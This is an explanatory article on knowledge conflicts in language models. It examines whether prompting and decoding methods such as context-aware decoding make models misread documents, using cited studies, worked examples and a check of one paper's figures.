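# Does making a language model ignore what it knows harm its comprehension and reasoning?

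## What does it mean for a language model to follow its context?

A language model is a computer program that learns from very large amounts of text to predict the next word, and it answers a question one word at a time. Its answers draw on two sources. *Parametric knowledge* is what the model stored during training in its weights, the numerical settings that training adjusts. The *context* is text that a user or software supplies with the question, such as a contract, a news article or a page of search results. Usually the two agree, or the context adds information. When they support different answers, researchers call this a *knowledge conflict*. *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021) formally defines the problem for question-answering systems.

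Changes of office are a common cause. Suppose a model was asked in June 2025 who the chancellor of Germany was. Friedrich Merz had replaced Olaf Scholz the month before, but a model whose training text stopped in 2024 could only have learned that Scholz was chancellor. DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, the German broadcaster's account of a joint test by public media, lists Scholz as chancellor and Jens Stoltenberg as head of NATO among the assistants' outdated answers. RNZ (2025), New Zealand's public broadcaster, reported that three assistants in the same test named Francis as pope after Leo XIV had succeeded him. Journalists from 22 broadcasters took part in the test, and the European Broadcasting Union's full report, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), found significant accuracy problems in a fifth of the answers.

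The common remedy is *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG). A search component finds documents relevant to the question, and the system adds them to the prompt before the model answers. An operator can keep answers current by updating the documents, without paying to retrain the model. The survey *Conflicts in Texts* (2025) notes that outdated facts are a prevalent cause of conflict. Other causes include falsehoods in the training text and, according to *ConflictBank* (2024), a collection of test cases, words and names with several meanings.

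RAG does not guarantee a current answer. The search may return an old page, or the model may answer "Scholz" even when given an article about Merz's government. The assistants in the broadcasters' test could look things up, so an outdated name in a reply could have come from either failure.

### Faithfulness, accuracy, comprehension and reasoning

Suppose the search works and the prompt contains the sentence "Friedrich Merz has succeeded Olaf Scholz as chancellor, with Lars Klingbeil as his deputy." The reply "Merz" has *context faithfulness*, because the context supports it. It also has *factual accuracy*, because it is true, whereas the reply "Scholz" has neither property.

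Now suppose the model replies "Klingbeil". It has taken a name from the document instead of repeating its old answer, but the name is wrong. This is a failure of *comprehension*, which means working out correctly what the context says and implies. Because the model is already using the document, a method that makes it rely more on the document may not fix the error.

The document can also be wrong. If a hoax page names Klingbeil as chancellor, a model that answers "Klingbeil" has read the page correctly and answered faithfully, but the answer is false. A model with newer training data might answer "Merz", which would be accurate but unfaithful to the page.

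*Reasoning* means combining several statements into a conclusion that none of them contains. To answer "Does the new chancellor belong to the same party as the old one?", the model has to take the two names from the sentence about Merz, recall each person's party from its weights, and compare the two. Other questions need several steps but no outside facts, because the context contains all the facts required.

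Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) formally define the gap between faithfulness and accuracy in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*. The two lines below restate their definitions using sets. $C$ is the set of claims an answer makes, $S$ the claims the reference text supports, $X$ the claims it contradicts, and $F$ the specific factual claims, such as names and dates, that are false.

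$$\text{unfaithful if } C \not\subseteq S$$

$$\text{incorrect if } C \cap (X \cup F) \neq \emptyset$$

A claim can lack support without being false. If the model is given the sentence about Merz and replies "Merz, a Christian Democrat", the party is right but the sentence does not mention it, so the reply is unfaithful by the upper line and correct by the lower. Confusing support with correctness causes practical problems. Valjakka and colleagues had seven language models grade answers that people had already graded for correctness. For most pairings of grader and answering model, the model's grades agreed better with the human grades when the instructions asked about correctness rather than support.

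Their lower line needs one change to fit knowledge conflicts. It counts any contradiction of the reference as an error, which is reasonable when the reference is a dataset's accepted answer. But with the hoax page as the reference, a model that answered "Merz" would be marked wrong. Factual accuracy, as used here, depends only on what is true in the world. Faithfulness is usually measured more loosely than the upper line requires, since most conflict tests use short answers and check only whether the reply gives the answer the context supports.

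The terms "hallucination" and "faithfulness" are ambiguous here. *HalluLens* (2025) defines hallucination as inconsistency with the user's input or with the training data, but under a knowledge conflict "Merz" and "Scholz" are each consistent with only one of these. Some researchers use "faithfulness" for a separate subject, whether an explanation truly represents the model's internal reasoning, as the survey *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (2025) points out.

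In *Desiderata for the Context Use of Question Answering Systems*, Shaier, Hunter and von der Wense (2024) argue that models should always prioritize relevant context over parametric knowledge, because the world keeps changing. Longpre and colleagues take a less absolute position. When they replaced a number or date in a passage with a name, which made the passage nonsensical, their model kept its original answer at least 83% of the time on questions like those in its training set. They interpret this as accidental, partial protection against misinformation.

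### How researchers build a conflict

To test any of this, researchers need many cases in which the context and the model's own answer differ. They can get these cases in three main ways, and the results depend heavily on which one they use.

Longpre and colleagues used *entity substitution* to test versions of T5, a Google language model, that they had trained further on question-answering data. They took a question, its answer and a passage containing the answer, and replaced every occurrence of the answer in the passage with another name. In one example, the altered passage said that the United States declared war on Taiwan in April 1917, during the First World War. When asked whom the United States fought, the model still answered "Germany". The version trained on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, rarely gave the substituted answer more than half the time and reverted to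 the original answer up to 20% of the time. The version trained on news questions reverted up to 75% of the time.

Substituting answers is easy, and the researcher knows exactly what changed, but it damages the text. Human graders found 84% of the passages fluent after a swap with another answer of the same type, compared with 98% of the originals, and the rest of the passage still describes the old answer. In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) give the example of a sentence in which London is the capital of the USA and has the Washington Monument. ChatGPT answered "Washington D.C." This counts as a failure to follow the context, but a careful human reader might well conclude that the sentence contains a mistake, so the test can penalize a model for reading well. Larger models in the same families gave their own answers more often in this test, and Xie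 and colleagues suspect that they are more sensitive to incoherence.

Their alternative is *fluent counter-evidence*. They first ask the model a question without any context (*closed-book*) and have it write out the background to its answer. In their example, the model names Demis Hassabis as the chief scientist of Google DeepMind. They change the answer to Jeff Dean and instruct ChatGPT to write a passage from scratch that supports it. A separate program then checks that each passage supports its answer. The model must also repeat its original answer when it sees its own background text, which screens out answers it held only weakly.

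The same models that had resisted substitution mostly followed passages of this kind when they were the only evidence. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) summarizes the two literatures by saying that models kept their own answers despite the document 47% of the time under substitution, but followed the document 96% of the time when the evidence was fluent. He attributes the difference to coherence. His own experiments do not vary coherence, and in them newer models such as GPT-5.5 also followed a lone contradicting sentence most of the time. Xie and colleagues provide better evidence because they tested both constructions on the same models and the same collection of questions.

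Whether a model follows its context also depends on how much evidence the context contains and which answer that evidence supports. When Xie and colleagues showed GPT-4 two passages that contradicted its own answer, it kept that answer in 8.9% of the cases where it chose either its own answer or the competing one. With one passage supporting each answer, the figure was 65.4%. In *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022), a system trained to read many passages at once almost never relied on memorized answers when the retrieved passages reliably contained an answer.

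Both constructions usually put something false in the context, so the faithful answer is usually wrong. In the office-holder case, the document is right and the model is out of date, so the faithful answer is correct. In *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024) tested models on facts they already had wrong or out of date. They collected closed-book answers, kept the wrong ones that contradicted a real, accurate document, and asked those questions again with the document in the prompt.

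Llama2-7B, a small open model from Meta, now kept its wrong answer in only 1.6% of cases, averaged over six sets of questions. It switched to the correct answer in 77.0% and to a different wrong answer in 21.3%, so most of its remaining errors were new ones. The test assumes perfect retrieval, with the answer always somewhere in the document, so it leaves out the old or irrelevant pages that a real search returns.

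Some of the remaining errors are hard to classify as either ignoring the document or misreading it. One document reports that Coldplay headlined a Super Bowl halftime show with Beyoncé as a special guest. Asked for the main performer, a model whose closed-book answer was Beyoncé gave the same answer again. It may have ignored the document, or it may have found the expected name there and misjudged her role. Kortukov and colleagues tested the effect of such a name by adding the model's wrong answer after the document, under the label "Unrelated text". On SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, Llama2-7B then kept its wrong answer in 12.0% of cases instead of 0.4%, and its correct answers fell from 90.3% to 77.3%. Parametric knowledge can clearly interfere with reading, which is a good argument for weakening it.

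The opposite experiment, masking the wrong answer where it already occurred in the document, was less encouraging. On questions paired with search results, Llama2-7B's retained answers fell from 2.2% to 0.7%, but its correct answers also fell slightly, from 61.5% to 60.9%. Masking had mostly replaced one wrong answer with another. Kortukov and colleagues suspect that the model's limited reading ability is the cause, though masking also damages the document a little.

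### Three measures, and what one of them leaves out

Much of the literature scores these tests with three numbers. *Context recall* (ConR) is the share of responses that contain the context's answer. *Memory recall* (MemR) is the share that contain the model's own earlier answer. The *memorization ratio*, which Longpre and colleagues introduced, compares the two:

$$MR = \frac{MemR}{MemR + ConR}$$

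A low MR means the model seldom gives its own answer instead of the context's. The formula excludes responses that contain neither answer.

That omission can make a loss look like a gain. Suppose a model answers 100 questions about new office-holders, each paired with an accurate article, before and after a change meant to make it more faithful.

| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New office-holder (the context's answer, correct) | 60 | 52 |
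| Old office-holder (the model's earlier answer) | 20 | 5 |
| Somebody else | 20 | 43 |
| MR | 20/80 = 25% | 5/57 = 8.8% |

MR has fallen by nearly two thirds, and the model gives eight fewer correct answers. It gives the old name less often, but mostly because it now gives other wrong names instead.

Real results show the same pattern. In *ParamMute*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran Llama3-8B-Instruct on news questions whose accurate articles contradicted the model's closed-book answers. With a prompt that pressed the model to answer from the article, MR improved from 12.03% to 9.25%, but context recall fell from 60.27% to 52.03%. Memory recall fell less, from 8.24% to 5.30%, so the prompt removed more correct answers than answers from memory.

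MR can also fall without this drawback. Longpre and colleagues trained a model on a mixture of ordinary and substituted passages, and its MR on questions from the training set dropped from 29.5% to 2.6%. Exact-match accuracy on the unaltered versions of those questions also fell, from 70.9% to 64.9%, but on the news questions, which the model had not trained on, it rose from 21.4% to 25.8%. Accuracy on the familiar questions may have fallen partly because the model had to find in the passage some answers it had previously recalled from memory. MR fell on both sets, so a drop in MR alone does not show whether accuracy rose or fell.

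Not every response outside the formula is a misreading, either. Longpre and colleagues examined 40 such responses to passages with same-type substitutions. Of these, 47.5% appeared nowhere in the passage and 17.5% were unrelated pieces of it. But 12.5% were variants of the substituted answer, such as "Amsterdam" for "New Amsterdam", and another 12.5% were different answers that the passage also supported. The sample is small, but it shows that these leftover responses need inspection before anyone counts them as comprehension errors.

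*Suppression* is any method that reduces the influence of parametric knowledge on the answer, whether through the prompt, the way the model selects words, its inner layers or further training. It aims to eliminate replies like "Scholz", and success usually shows up in MR. But eliminating those replies doesn't determine whether the model answers "Merz" or "Klingbeil" instead. When suppression makes a model more faithful, does it also make the model worse at reading and reasoning?

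## How are models made to set aside what they know, and why might that harm their reading?

An operator who wants a model to answer from a document can say so in the prompt or change how the software picks each word. Both approaches leave the model unchanged, unlike methods that suppress some of its layers or train it further.

### Asking the model to rely on the text

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Context-faithful Prompting for Large Language Models*, compared several ways of wording a question about a document. The *attributed prompt* adds "based on the given text" to the question. The *opinion-based prompt* presents the document as somebody's statement. For example, the model might read that Bob said Merz has succeeded Scholz, and then be asked who is chancellor in Bob's opinion. Zhou and colleagues reason that people often answer factual questions from memory, but need to know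 what Bob said to learn his opinion.

The main test gave GPT-3.5 passages with substituted answers, using only questions the model had answered correctly without a passage. With a plain prompt, 59.0% of replies contained the passage's answer and 32.1% contained the remembered one. With the Bob prompt, the figures were 79.4% and 9.8%, so the rise in passage answers nearly matched the fall in remembered ones. Adding a written instruction to the Bob prompt cut remembered answers further, to 7.9%, but did not increase passage answers, which stood at 79.1%. Assuming few replies contained both answers, the share containing neither rose from about 9% with the plain prompt to 13% with the combined one.

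Worked examples in the prompt made a larger difference. When the examples contained true passages, GPT-3.5 gave its remembered answer more often than with no examples, and did so 49.4% of the time with the plain wording. Zhou and colleagues suspect that such examples teach the model that it can answer without reading. Examples with false passages had the opposite effect. Used with the combined prompt, they reduced remembered answers to 2.8% and raised the passage's answers to 90.9%.

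The same prompts also helped GPT-3.5 notice when a document did not answer the question. It was tested on 113 multiple-choice questions about recent news, each with an "I don't know" option. Its accuracy on the unanswerable questions rose from 30.6% with the plain prompt to 87.8% with the combined one, and it got every answerable question right with both, so its reading improved. With three worked examples in the prompt, a smaller model, Llama 2 7B, also improved on unanswerable questions, from 69.4% to 91.8%, but its accuracy on answerable ones fell from 56.5% to 43.5%.

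When the passage agreed with GPT-3.5's memory, the combined prompt made little difference, with the right answer appearing in 90.5% of replies with the prompt and 92.1% without it. Zhou and colleagues did not test questions that require several steps of reasoning.

In *Intuitive or Dependent?*, Ying, Cao and colleagues (2023) told models to play one of two roles. The "dependent role" is a minor with no formal education and virtually no knowledge, who must answer only from the document provided. The "intuitive role" is an all-knowing expert who must not believe any of the document. The models used correct documents best in the dependent role and resisted false ones best in the intuitive role. On a scale from −1 (always follows the document) to 1 (always follows memory), the two roles shifted GPT-4's score by 0.8 and Llama 2 13B's by 0.31.

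A model cannot follow the dependent role literally, because someone with virtually no knowledge could not read the document. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) tried this prompt on Llama 3.1 8B in *FaithfulRAG*, and accuracy collapsed on two of four question sets because the model refused to answer.

### Changing how the model picks words

Before a model writes a word, it gives every candidate a score called a *logit*. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities, and a lead of one point makes a word about 2.7 times as likely as its rival. *Contrastive decoding* changes the scores by comparing two sets of predictions. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, introduced the version that most later work on knowledge conflicts builds on, *context-aware decoding* (CAD). The software runs the model twice at each step, once with the document and the question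 and once with the question alone, and combines the results:

$$\text{score} = (1 + a) \times \text{logit with context} - a \times \text{logit without context}$$

Equivalently, CAD takes the ordinary score and adds $a$ times the amount by which the document raised it. With $a = 0$, the score doesn't change. Shi and colleagues use $a = 0.5$ for summaries and $a = 1$ for knowledge conflicts. In their example, a document lists Argentina's World Cup wins in 1978, 1986 and 2022, but LLaMA still answers that Argentina has won two. The document makes "three" more likely, and CAD enlarges that increase enough that LLaMA answers "three".

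CAD can turn a right answer into a wrong one. Suppose the document contains the sentence about Merz, Scholz and Klingbeil, and the question is who is chancellor. The model reads the sentence correctly but not confidently, and gives "Merz" a score of 5 and "Klingbeil" 4. Without the document it gives "Merz" 4, because its training text often mentioned him as a candidate for the job, and "Klingbeil" only 1. Ordinary decoding picks "Merz". CAD with $a = 1$ gives "Merz" 2 × 5 − 4 = 6 and "Klingbeil" 2 × 4 − 1 = 7, so it picks "Klingbeil". The document raised Klingbeil's score by three points and Merz's by only one, because parametric knowledge already supported Merz.

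Suppose the model also gives Scholz, the outdated answer that CAD should remove, a score of 7 without the document and 5.5 with it.

| | With context | Without context | CAD, a = 0.3 | CAD, a = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Merz (correct) | 5 | 4 | 5.3 | 6 |
| Klingbeil (misreading) | 4 | 1 | 4.9 | 7 |
| Scholz (outdated) | 5.5 | 7 | 5.05 | 4 |

Ordinary decoding now gives the outdated answer. CAD corrects it when $a$ is between 0.2 and 0.5, but above 0.5 it produces a misreading instead. The operator can't tell in advance what these scores mean, and so can't know which strength suits a given question.

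Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, derive the general condition. Let $m_c$ be the right answer's lead over a competitor with the context and $m_0$ its lead without. In the notation used here, CAD changes the lead to

$$m_c - a\,(m_0 - m_c)$$

If the model reads correctly, so that $m_c$ is positive, CAD can reverse the order only when $m_0$ is larger than $m_c$, meaning the right answer leads by more without the document than with it. The reversal then happens once $a$ exceeds $m_c / (m_0 - m_c)$. Merz leads Klingbeil by 1 with the document and by 3 without it, so the threshold is 0.5. Merz trails Scholz without the document, so a larger $a$ can only help him against Scholz. CAD therefore works as intended against the remembered wrong answer, but it can favor other wrong answers that the model's memory counted against. Jiang and colleagues also point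 out that CAD acts on the marker that ends an answer, so it can shorten or lengthen a reply for reasons unrelated to knowledge.

Such reversals happen in practice. In *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding*, Tao and Agrawal (2026) asked a model who played Dumbledore after the first actor died, and supplied a passage in which Michael Gambon continues the role. The model answered "Michael Gambon" with and without the passage, but CAD changed the answer to "Richard Harris", the actor who had died. So did two successors that adjust the strength at every step, one of them *CoCoA* (2025). In another case, the model named the wrong voice actor for a cartoon dinosaur. The passage corrected the answer to Sam Elliott, but all three rules changed that to "Woody Harrelson". The quoted passages name neither Harris nor Harrelson, but a contrastive rule favours whatever word the document makes more likely, even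 if the document doesn't contain it.

Shi and colleagues nevertheless report large gains. CAD raised the exact-match accuracy of LLaMA 30B from 9.6% to 37.7% on passages with substituted answers, and from 23.8% to 34.0% on the unaltered passages. It also helped with instructions that go against a memorized phrase, such as a request to complete "Better late than" with the word "early". The large gains came from models that scored poorly without CAD. FLAN-T5 11B, whose training had included these questions, scored 85.5% on the unaltered passages without CAD and 82.5% with it. Its score on the substituted passages rose from 73.0% to 77.1%.

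CAD makes its adjustment whether or not there is a conflict. Yuan, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Discerning and Resolving Knowledge Conflicts through Adaptive Decoding with Contextual Information-Entropy Constraint*, proposed COIECD to limit it to the words where a conflict seems to exist. Their idea is that a document which agrees with the model reads like something the model could have written itself. For each candidate word, COIECD measures how surprising the word is given the document, and subtracts the average surprise that the model expects without the document (the *entropy*). If the difference stays within a certain band, the method assumes no conflict. With $p_c$ and $p_0$ as the word's probability with and without the context, the rule is

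$$\text{score} = \begin{cases} \log p_0 + a\,(\log p_c - \log p_0) & \text{inside the band} \\ \log p_c + a\,(\log p_c - \log p_0) & \text{outside the band} \end{cases}$$

Yuan and colleagues recommend $a = 1$. The upper line then reduces to $\log p_c$, the ordinary score with the document, and the lower line is CAD. In the invented example, "Merz" would score higher than "Klingbeil" if both names fell inside the band, and lower if both fell outside. Surprise is only a rough guide here because a correct new name and a misread one can both be surprising.

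Yuan and colleagues sorted the Natural Questions set by whether the passage conflicted with what Llama 2 13B already believed, and measured exact-match accuracy in percent:

| | Conflict | No conflict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary decoding | 38.45 | 73.05 |
| CAD | 40.53 | 67.50 |
| COIECD | 39.88 | 72.37 |

CAD gained two points where there was a conflict and lost more than five where there was none. COIECD kept most of the gain and avoided most of the loss. For FLAN-T5 3B, CAD lowered accuracy from 45.16% to 39.34% with a conflict and from 52.20% to 35.68% without one. The gains also disappeared when a search system chose the passages. In that test, Llama-style ordinary decoding scored 16.80% on conflicting questions, compared with 16.23% for CAD and 16.84% for COIECD.

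The most favourable result for CAD comes from StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several steps of reasoning. Llama 2 13B's accuracy rose from 57.36% to 77.31% on questions with a conflict and fell from 96.54% to 89.33% on the others. But a yes-or-no question has only two possible answers, so steering the model away from the one it remembers leaves only the other. Steering it away from "Scholz" would still leave it to choose between "Merz" and "Klingbeil".

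### The argument that suppression causes misreading

Zhang and colleagues argue that these prompts and decoding rules lower the model's confidence in its own knowledge without examining how that knowledge differs from the document, and that this makes the model more likely to misread. In their tests, wrong answers that repeated the model's memory (*overconfidence errors*) became rarer, while wrong answers taken from the document (*incorrect-match errors*) increased by nearly the same amount. They infer the cause from these counts. None of their experiments varied how much background knowledge the model could use, and the counts alone don't show whether the methods caused new misreadings or exposed old ones that the remembered answers had hidden.

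Their argument also combines two complaints, that the model misunderstands the document and that it accepts the document's claims without judging whether they are true. Only the first concerns comprehension. The second concerns factual accuracy, which their own tests are poorly suited to measure. The altered passages made false claims and the scoring counted the false answers as correct, so a model that judged the passages critically would have lost marks.

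The part about comprehension assumes that reading requires background knowledge, that this knowledge helps to catch misreadings, and that suppressing an outdated fact also weakens this background knowledge.

### Does reading require background knowledge?

A reader has to supply unstated information to understand even the sentence "Friedrich Merz has succeeded Olaf Scholz as chancellor, with Lars Klingbeil as his deputy." The reader has to know that "succeeded" here means "replaced" and that "his" refers to Merz, and has to infer that Scholz has left office.

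People rely on what they already know to understand a passage. In *Contextual Prerequisites for Understanding* (1972), Bransford and Johnson had people listen to a vaguely worded passage about washing clothes. Those who learned the topic beforehand recalled about twice as many of its ideas as those who learned it afterwards or not at all. Everyone knew how to do laundry, so the difference was whether they could apply that knowledge while listening. Suppression is meant to stop a model from applying what it knows, so it might harm the model's comprehension in a similar way.

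Recht and Leslie (1988), in *Effect of Prior Knowledge on Good and Poor Readers' Memory of Text*, gave schoolchildren an account of part of a baseball game. Poor readers who knew a lot about baseball remembered more of the account than good readers who knew little. The children benefited from knowing how baseball works, not from already knowing what happened in that game. Knowledge conflicts, by contrast, usually concern particular facts, such as who holds an office.

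Language models can understand a text without knowing about its particular subject, at least in easy cases. Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2024), in *LLMs' Reading Comprehension Is Affected by Parametric Knowledge*, replaced the real people and things in 50 short texts with invented ones. In one text, the Zogloxians fought for women's rights, and the model had to answer what they fought for. GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mixtral answered almost perfectly, although they could not have learned anything about Zogloxians. They still needed to know what "fought for" and "rights" mean. The first premise therefore holds for the meanings of words and for general knowledge of how things work, but has much less support for the individual fact that the document contradicts. The texts were single plain sentences, so these results are little guide to articles that leave more for the reader to infer.

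### Does knowledge catch misreadings or cause them?

Tao and Agrawal provide some of the better evidence that a model's memory can protect it from being misled by what it reads. They wrote passages that mention something close to the answer without giving it. When asked when the United States normalized relations with China, a model correctly answered "January 1, 1979" without a passage. It changed its answer to "1978" after reading a passage that mentioned a major announcement that year. On 100 questions with passages of this kind, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 50% without the passage to 29% with it. GPT-5.2 also lost correct answers when given these passages.

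The model misread the passage when it took 1978 for the answer, and trusting its memory more would have prevented the mistake. But the prompt had told it to use only the supplied references, which did not contain the answer. Giving the remembered date would have been accurate but unfaithful to those references. The faithful response was to say that the answer wasn't there.

Basmov and colleagues rewrote their texts so that they no longer asserted anything. One text, for example, said only that the invented Zogloxians would have fought for women's rights if their society had been progressive. This does not say what the Zogloxians did fight for, so the model should decline to answer. All the models did much worse on such hypothetical statements than on plain ones, and they usually treated the supposition as a fact. Ignoring the qualifying words accounted for 94.64% of ChatGPT's errors on the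 rewritten texts about invented subjects. ChatGPT had no knowledge of these subjects to recall, so its memory could not have caused those errors and weakening it would not fix them.

Real subjects added a second problem. Models were more likely to take a supposition as fact when it matched what they already believed than when its subject was invented. When the supposition contradicted their beliefs, most models scored higher than on invented subjects. Basmov and colleagues examined 2,880 responses by hand and concluded that the models were often right for the wrong reason, because a contradiction made them decline to answer, whatever the sentence said. On plain statements that contradicted their beliefs, where the text did contain the answer, 93% of the errors were refusals of this sort. A model's knowledge is therefore a poor check on its reading, since a contradiction can lead it to reject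 correct readings as well as incorrect ones.

People have a similar weakness. Alvermann, Smith and Readence (1985) had sixth-grade pupils recall what they knew about a topic before reading about it. When the text conflicted with that knowledge, the pupils tended to let their own ideas override the text. Kortukov and colleagues found a similar effect in models when they added a model's old wrong answer after the document, which made the model much more likely to repeat that answer.

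If memory causes misreadings, suppressing it ought to reduce them. Basmov and colleagues tested this by telling the models to ignore their world knowledge and rely only on the text. Scores on the rewritten texts rose for most models, though hypothetical statements remained harder than plain ones and beliefs still affected the answers. This is direct evidence against the idea that suppression generally damages reading, but it is limited because declining to answer was the right response to every rewritten text. An instruction that simply made the models more cautious would also have raised their scores. Such caution can lower accuracy on answerable questions, as it did for Llama 2 7B in Zhou and colleagues' test.

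The second premise is therefore true of only some of the knowledge relevant to a single question. When a model reads about the new German government, its belief that Scholz is chancellor interferes with its reading, but its knowledge that Merz was running for the office and that Klingbeil leads a different party makes the correct reading more plausible. An ideal method would weaken the belief about Scholz and leave the other knowledge unchanged.

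### Can suppression be selective?

Operators usually don't know which fact is outdated, so they can't single it out in a prompt. They have to tell the model to disregard everything it knows, or to stick to the text, and rely on it to interpret the instruction sensibly. GPT-3.5 apparently did so in Zhou and colleagues' tests, since its answers hardly worsened when the text agreed with its memory. Llama 3.1 8B's refusals suggest that some models interpret the uneducated-child prompt less sensibly.

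CAD is also blunt, but it leaves intact the internal knowledge structure that Zhang and colleagues write is undermined by suppression. When the model processes the document, it has all its background knowledge available, including the meanings of words and the political roles of Merz and Klingbeil. CAD then lowers the probability of every word that the question alone had made likely, regardless of why it was likely. In the two-name example, the model had read the sentence correctly, and the final subtraction spoiled the answer. The outcome for a user is the same as a misreading, but the developer needs to improve the rule for choosing between the two sets of predictions, not the model's reading. Tao and Agrawal's results support this. Their method usually picks one set of predictions or the other at each step, blends them for only 1 to 2% of words, and outperforms CAD.

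Harm is a more serious concern for methods that work inside the model, because weakening its recall of facts might also weaken its reasoning. Two studies from 2025 suggest that recall and reasoning are partly separable. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues removed the components of a model's weights that matter for few inputs and kept those that matter for many. The edited model became worse at recalling facts without a document, but it kept its ability to find facts in a supplied document and its general logical reasoning. This is close to what suppression would need, except that the model also became worse at arithmetic.

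Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues reached a similar conclusion using a different method in *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*. They switched off selected components in Qwen and Llama models while the models worked on artificial puzzles. Disabling one group of components lowered fact recall by up to 15% but left multi-step inference intact, while disabling another group had roughly the opposite effect. Most recall remained, so the separation they demonstrated is far from complete.

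Both results count against the strongest form of the premise, that a model's facts and reasoning are too entangled to weaken one without the other. But neither study separated an outdated fact from the useful ones around it. That matters when a model is asked whether the new chancellor belongs to the same party as the old one and the document gives only their names. A model that had lost its recall of facts but kept its reasoning could still compare two parties, but it wouldn't know which ones to compare.

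## Do prompts and decoding rules replace one kind of error with another?

The main evidence for the claim that suppressing a model's knowledge causes misreading is a count of wrong answers. Zhang and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on questions from SQuAD and MuSiQue, using documents in which Ying and colleagues had replaced the correct names with false ones. SQuAD questions usually depend on one sentence, while MuSiQue questions require connecting facts from several passages. The model answered with an ordinary prompt, with three prompts meant to make it more faithful to the documents, and with the decoding rules CAD and COIECD.

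An automatic rule then sorted the wrong answers into three groups. The model first answers each question closed-book, without the document. A wrong answer given with the document counts as an overconfidence error if it is identical to the closed-book answer, and as an incorrect-match error if it is different and appears in the document. The third group contains all other errors, including refusals and answers that do not appear in the document. For example, if the closed-book answer to "Who is chancellor?" is "Scholz" and the document is the sentence about Merz and his deputy Klingbeil, then "Scholz" would be an overconfidence error, "Klingbeil" an incorrect match, and "I can't tell" an error of the third kind.

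The rule compares words, so it can misidentify the cause of an error. In the Coldplay example, it would count the answer "Beyoncé" as overconfidence even if the error came from misreading her role in the document.

The results for MuSiQue, as percentages of all questions, were:

| | Overconfidence | Incorrect match | Other | All errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary prompt and decoding | 13.6 | 5.2 | 13.3 | 32.1 |
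| Attributed prompt | 9.8 | 4.9 | 22.4 | 37.1 |
| Bob prompt with instruction | 8.1 | 7.8 | 13.7 | 29.6 |
| Dependent role | 3.1 | 18.3 | 49.3 | 70.7 |
| CAD | 8.8 | 10.8 | 7.8 | 27.4 |
| COIECD | 5.7 | 17.7 | 10.7 | 34.1 |

Every method reduced overconfidence errors. CAD reduced them by 4.8 points but increased incorrect matches by 5.6, so its whole net gain came from the third group. COIECD reduced overconfidence errors by 7.9 points but increased incorrect matches by 12.5. The SQuAD results were similar. CAD reduced overconfidence errors from 16.4% to 10.7% and increased incorrect matches from 7.1% to 12.5%, while COIECD reduced overconfidence errors to 7.2% and increased incorrect matches to 20.2%.

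The prompts fit this pattern less well. The Bob prompt removed about twice as many overconfidence errors as it added incorrect matches, so the model became more accurate overall. The attributed prompt slightly reduced incorrect matches but raised errors in the third group by nine points. The model often refused to answer with the dependent role.

### Checking the arithmetic

Zhang and colleagues seem to have swapped two averages when they report that the faithfulness methods reduced overconfidence errors by 6.65 points and increased incorrect matches by 6.42. They compared prompts and decoding rules with the ordinary model on both question sets. In these four comparisons, overconfidence errors fell by 4.6, 7.4, 6.3 and 7.4 points, an average of 6.42. Incorrect matches rose by 1.2, 7.0, 9.1 and 9.3 points, an average of 6.65.

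The prompt figures are also inconsistent, because those for SQuAD come from the dependent role alone, whereas those for MuSiQue average the other two prompts. Using those two prompts for both datasets gives about 5.9 points fewer overconfidence errors and 6 points more incorrect matches. The two changes are nearly equal in all of these calculations.

A discrepancy in the COIECD results matters more. COIECD made the model worse according to one set of figures and better according to another. The ordinary model got about 32% of MuSiQue questions and 30.5% of SQuAD questions wrong. With COIECD, the error breakdown gives 34.1% and 35.0% wrong, but the accuracies in the main results, 70.5% and 71.8%, imply 29.5% and 28.2%. The paper's main text counts a reply as correct if it contains the accepted answer, while the appendix requires the two to be identical. The stricter definition would produce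 more errors, which may explain part of the gap.

The rise in incorrect matches holds despite this problem. Even if every surplus error were an incorrect match that should not have been counted, the share of incorrect matches would still have risen from 5.2% to 13.1% on MuSiQue and from 7.1% to 13.4% on SQuAD. It is still unclear whether COIECD made the model lose more right answers than it gained, and the argument that COIECD does damage depends on such a net loss.

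### Misreadings that memory had hidden

More wrong answers taken from the article do not necessarily mean worse reading. Suppose a model answers 100 questions about new office-holders, each with an accurate article. It answers 70 correctly, gives the old office-holder's name 20 times, and takes a wrong name from the article 10 times. Suppression stops it from giving old names, and it now gives 78 right answers and 22 wrong names from the articles. Its visible misreadings have more than doubled, even though it answers more questions correctly.

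Two quite different histories lead to these totals:

| | Suppression reveals misreadings | Suppression causes misreadings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old name becomes right answer | 8 | 20 |
| Old name becomes wrong name from the article | 12 | 0 |
| Right answer becomes wrong name from the article | 0 | 12 |
| Right answers afterwards | 78 | 78 |
| Wrong names from the article afterwards | 22 | 22 |

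In the first history, the model had misread 12 of the articles all along, which went unnoticed because it answered those questions from memory. In the second, it had read those articles correctly, and suppression made it misread 12 others. The histories differ in the first three rows but end with the same totals. Telling them apart requires comparing the answers to each question before and after suppression, but Zhang and colleagues report only totals.

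Totals do set a minimum, however. Let $R$ and $R'$ be the numbers of right answers before and after suppression, $G$ the number of questions that went from wrong to right, and $L$ the number that went from right to wrong. Then

$$R' - R = G - L, \quad\text{so}\quad L \ge R - R'$$

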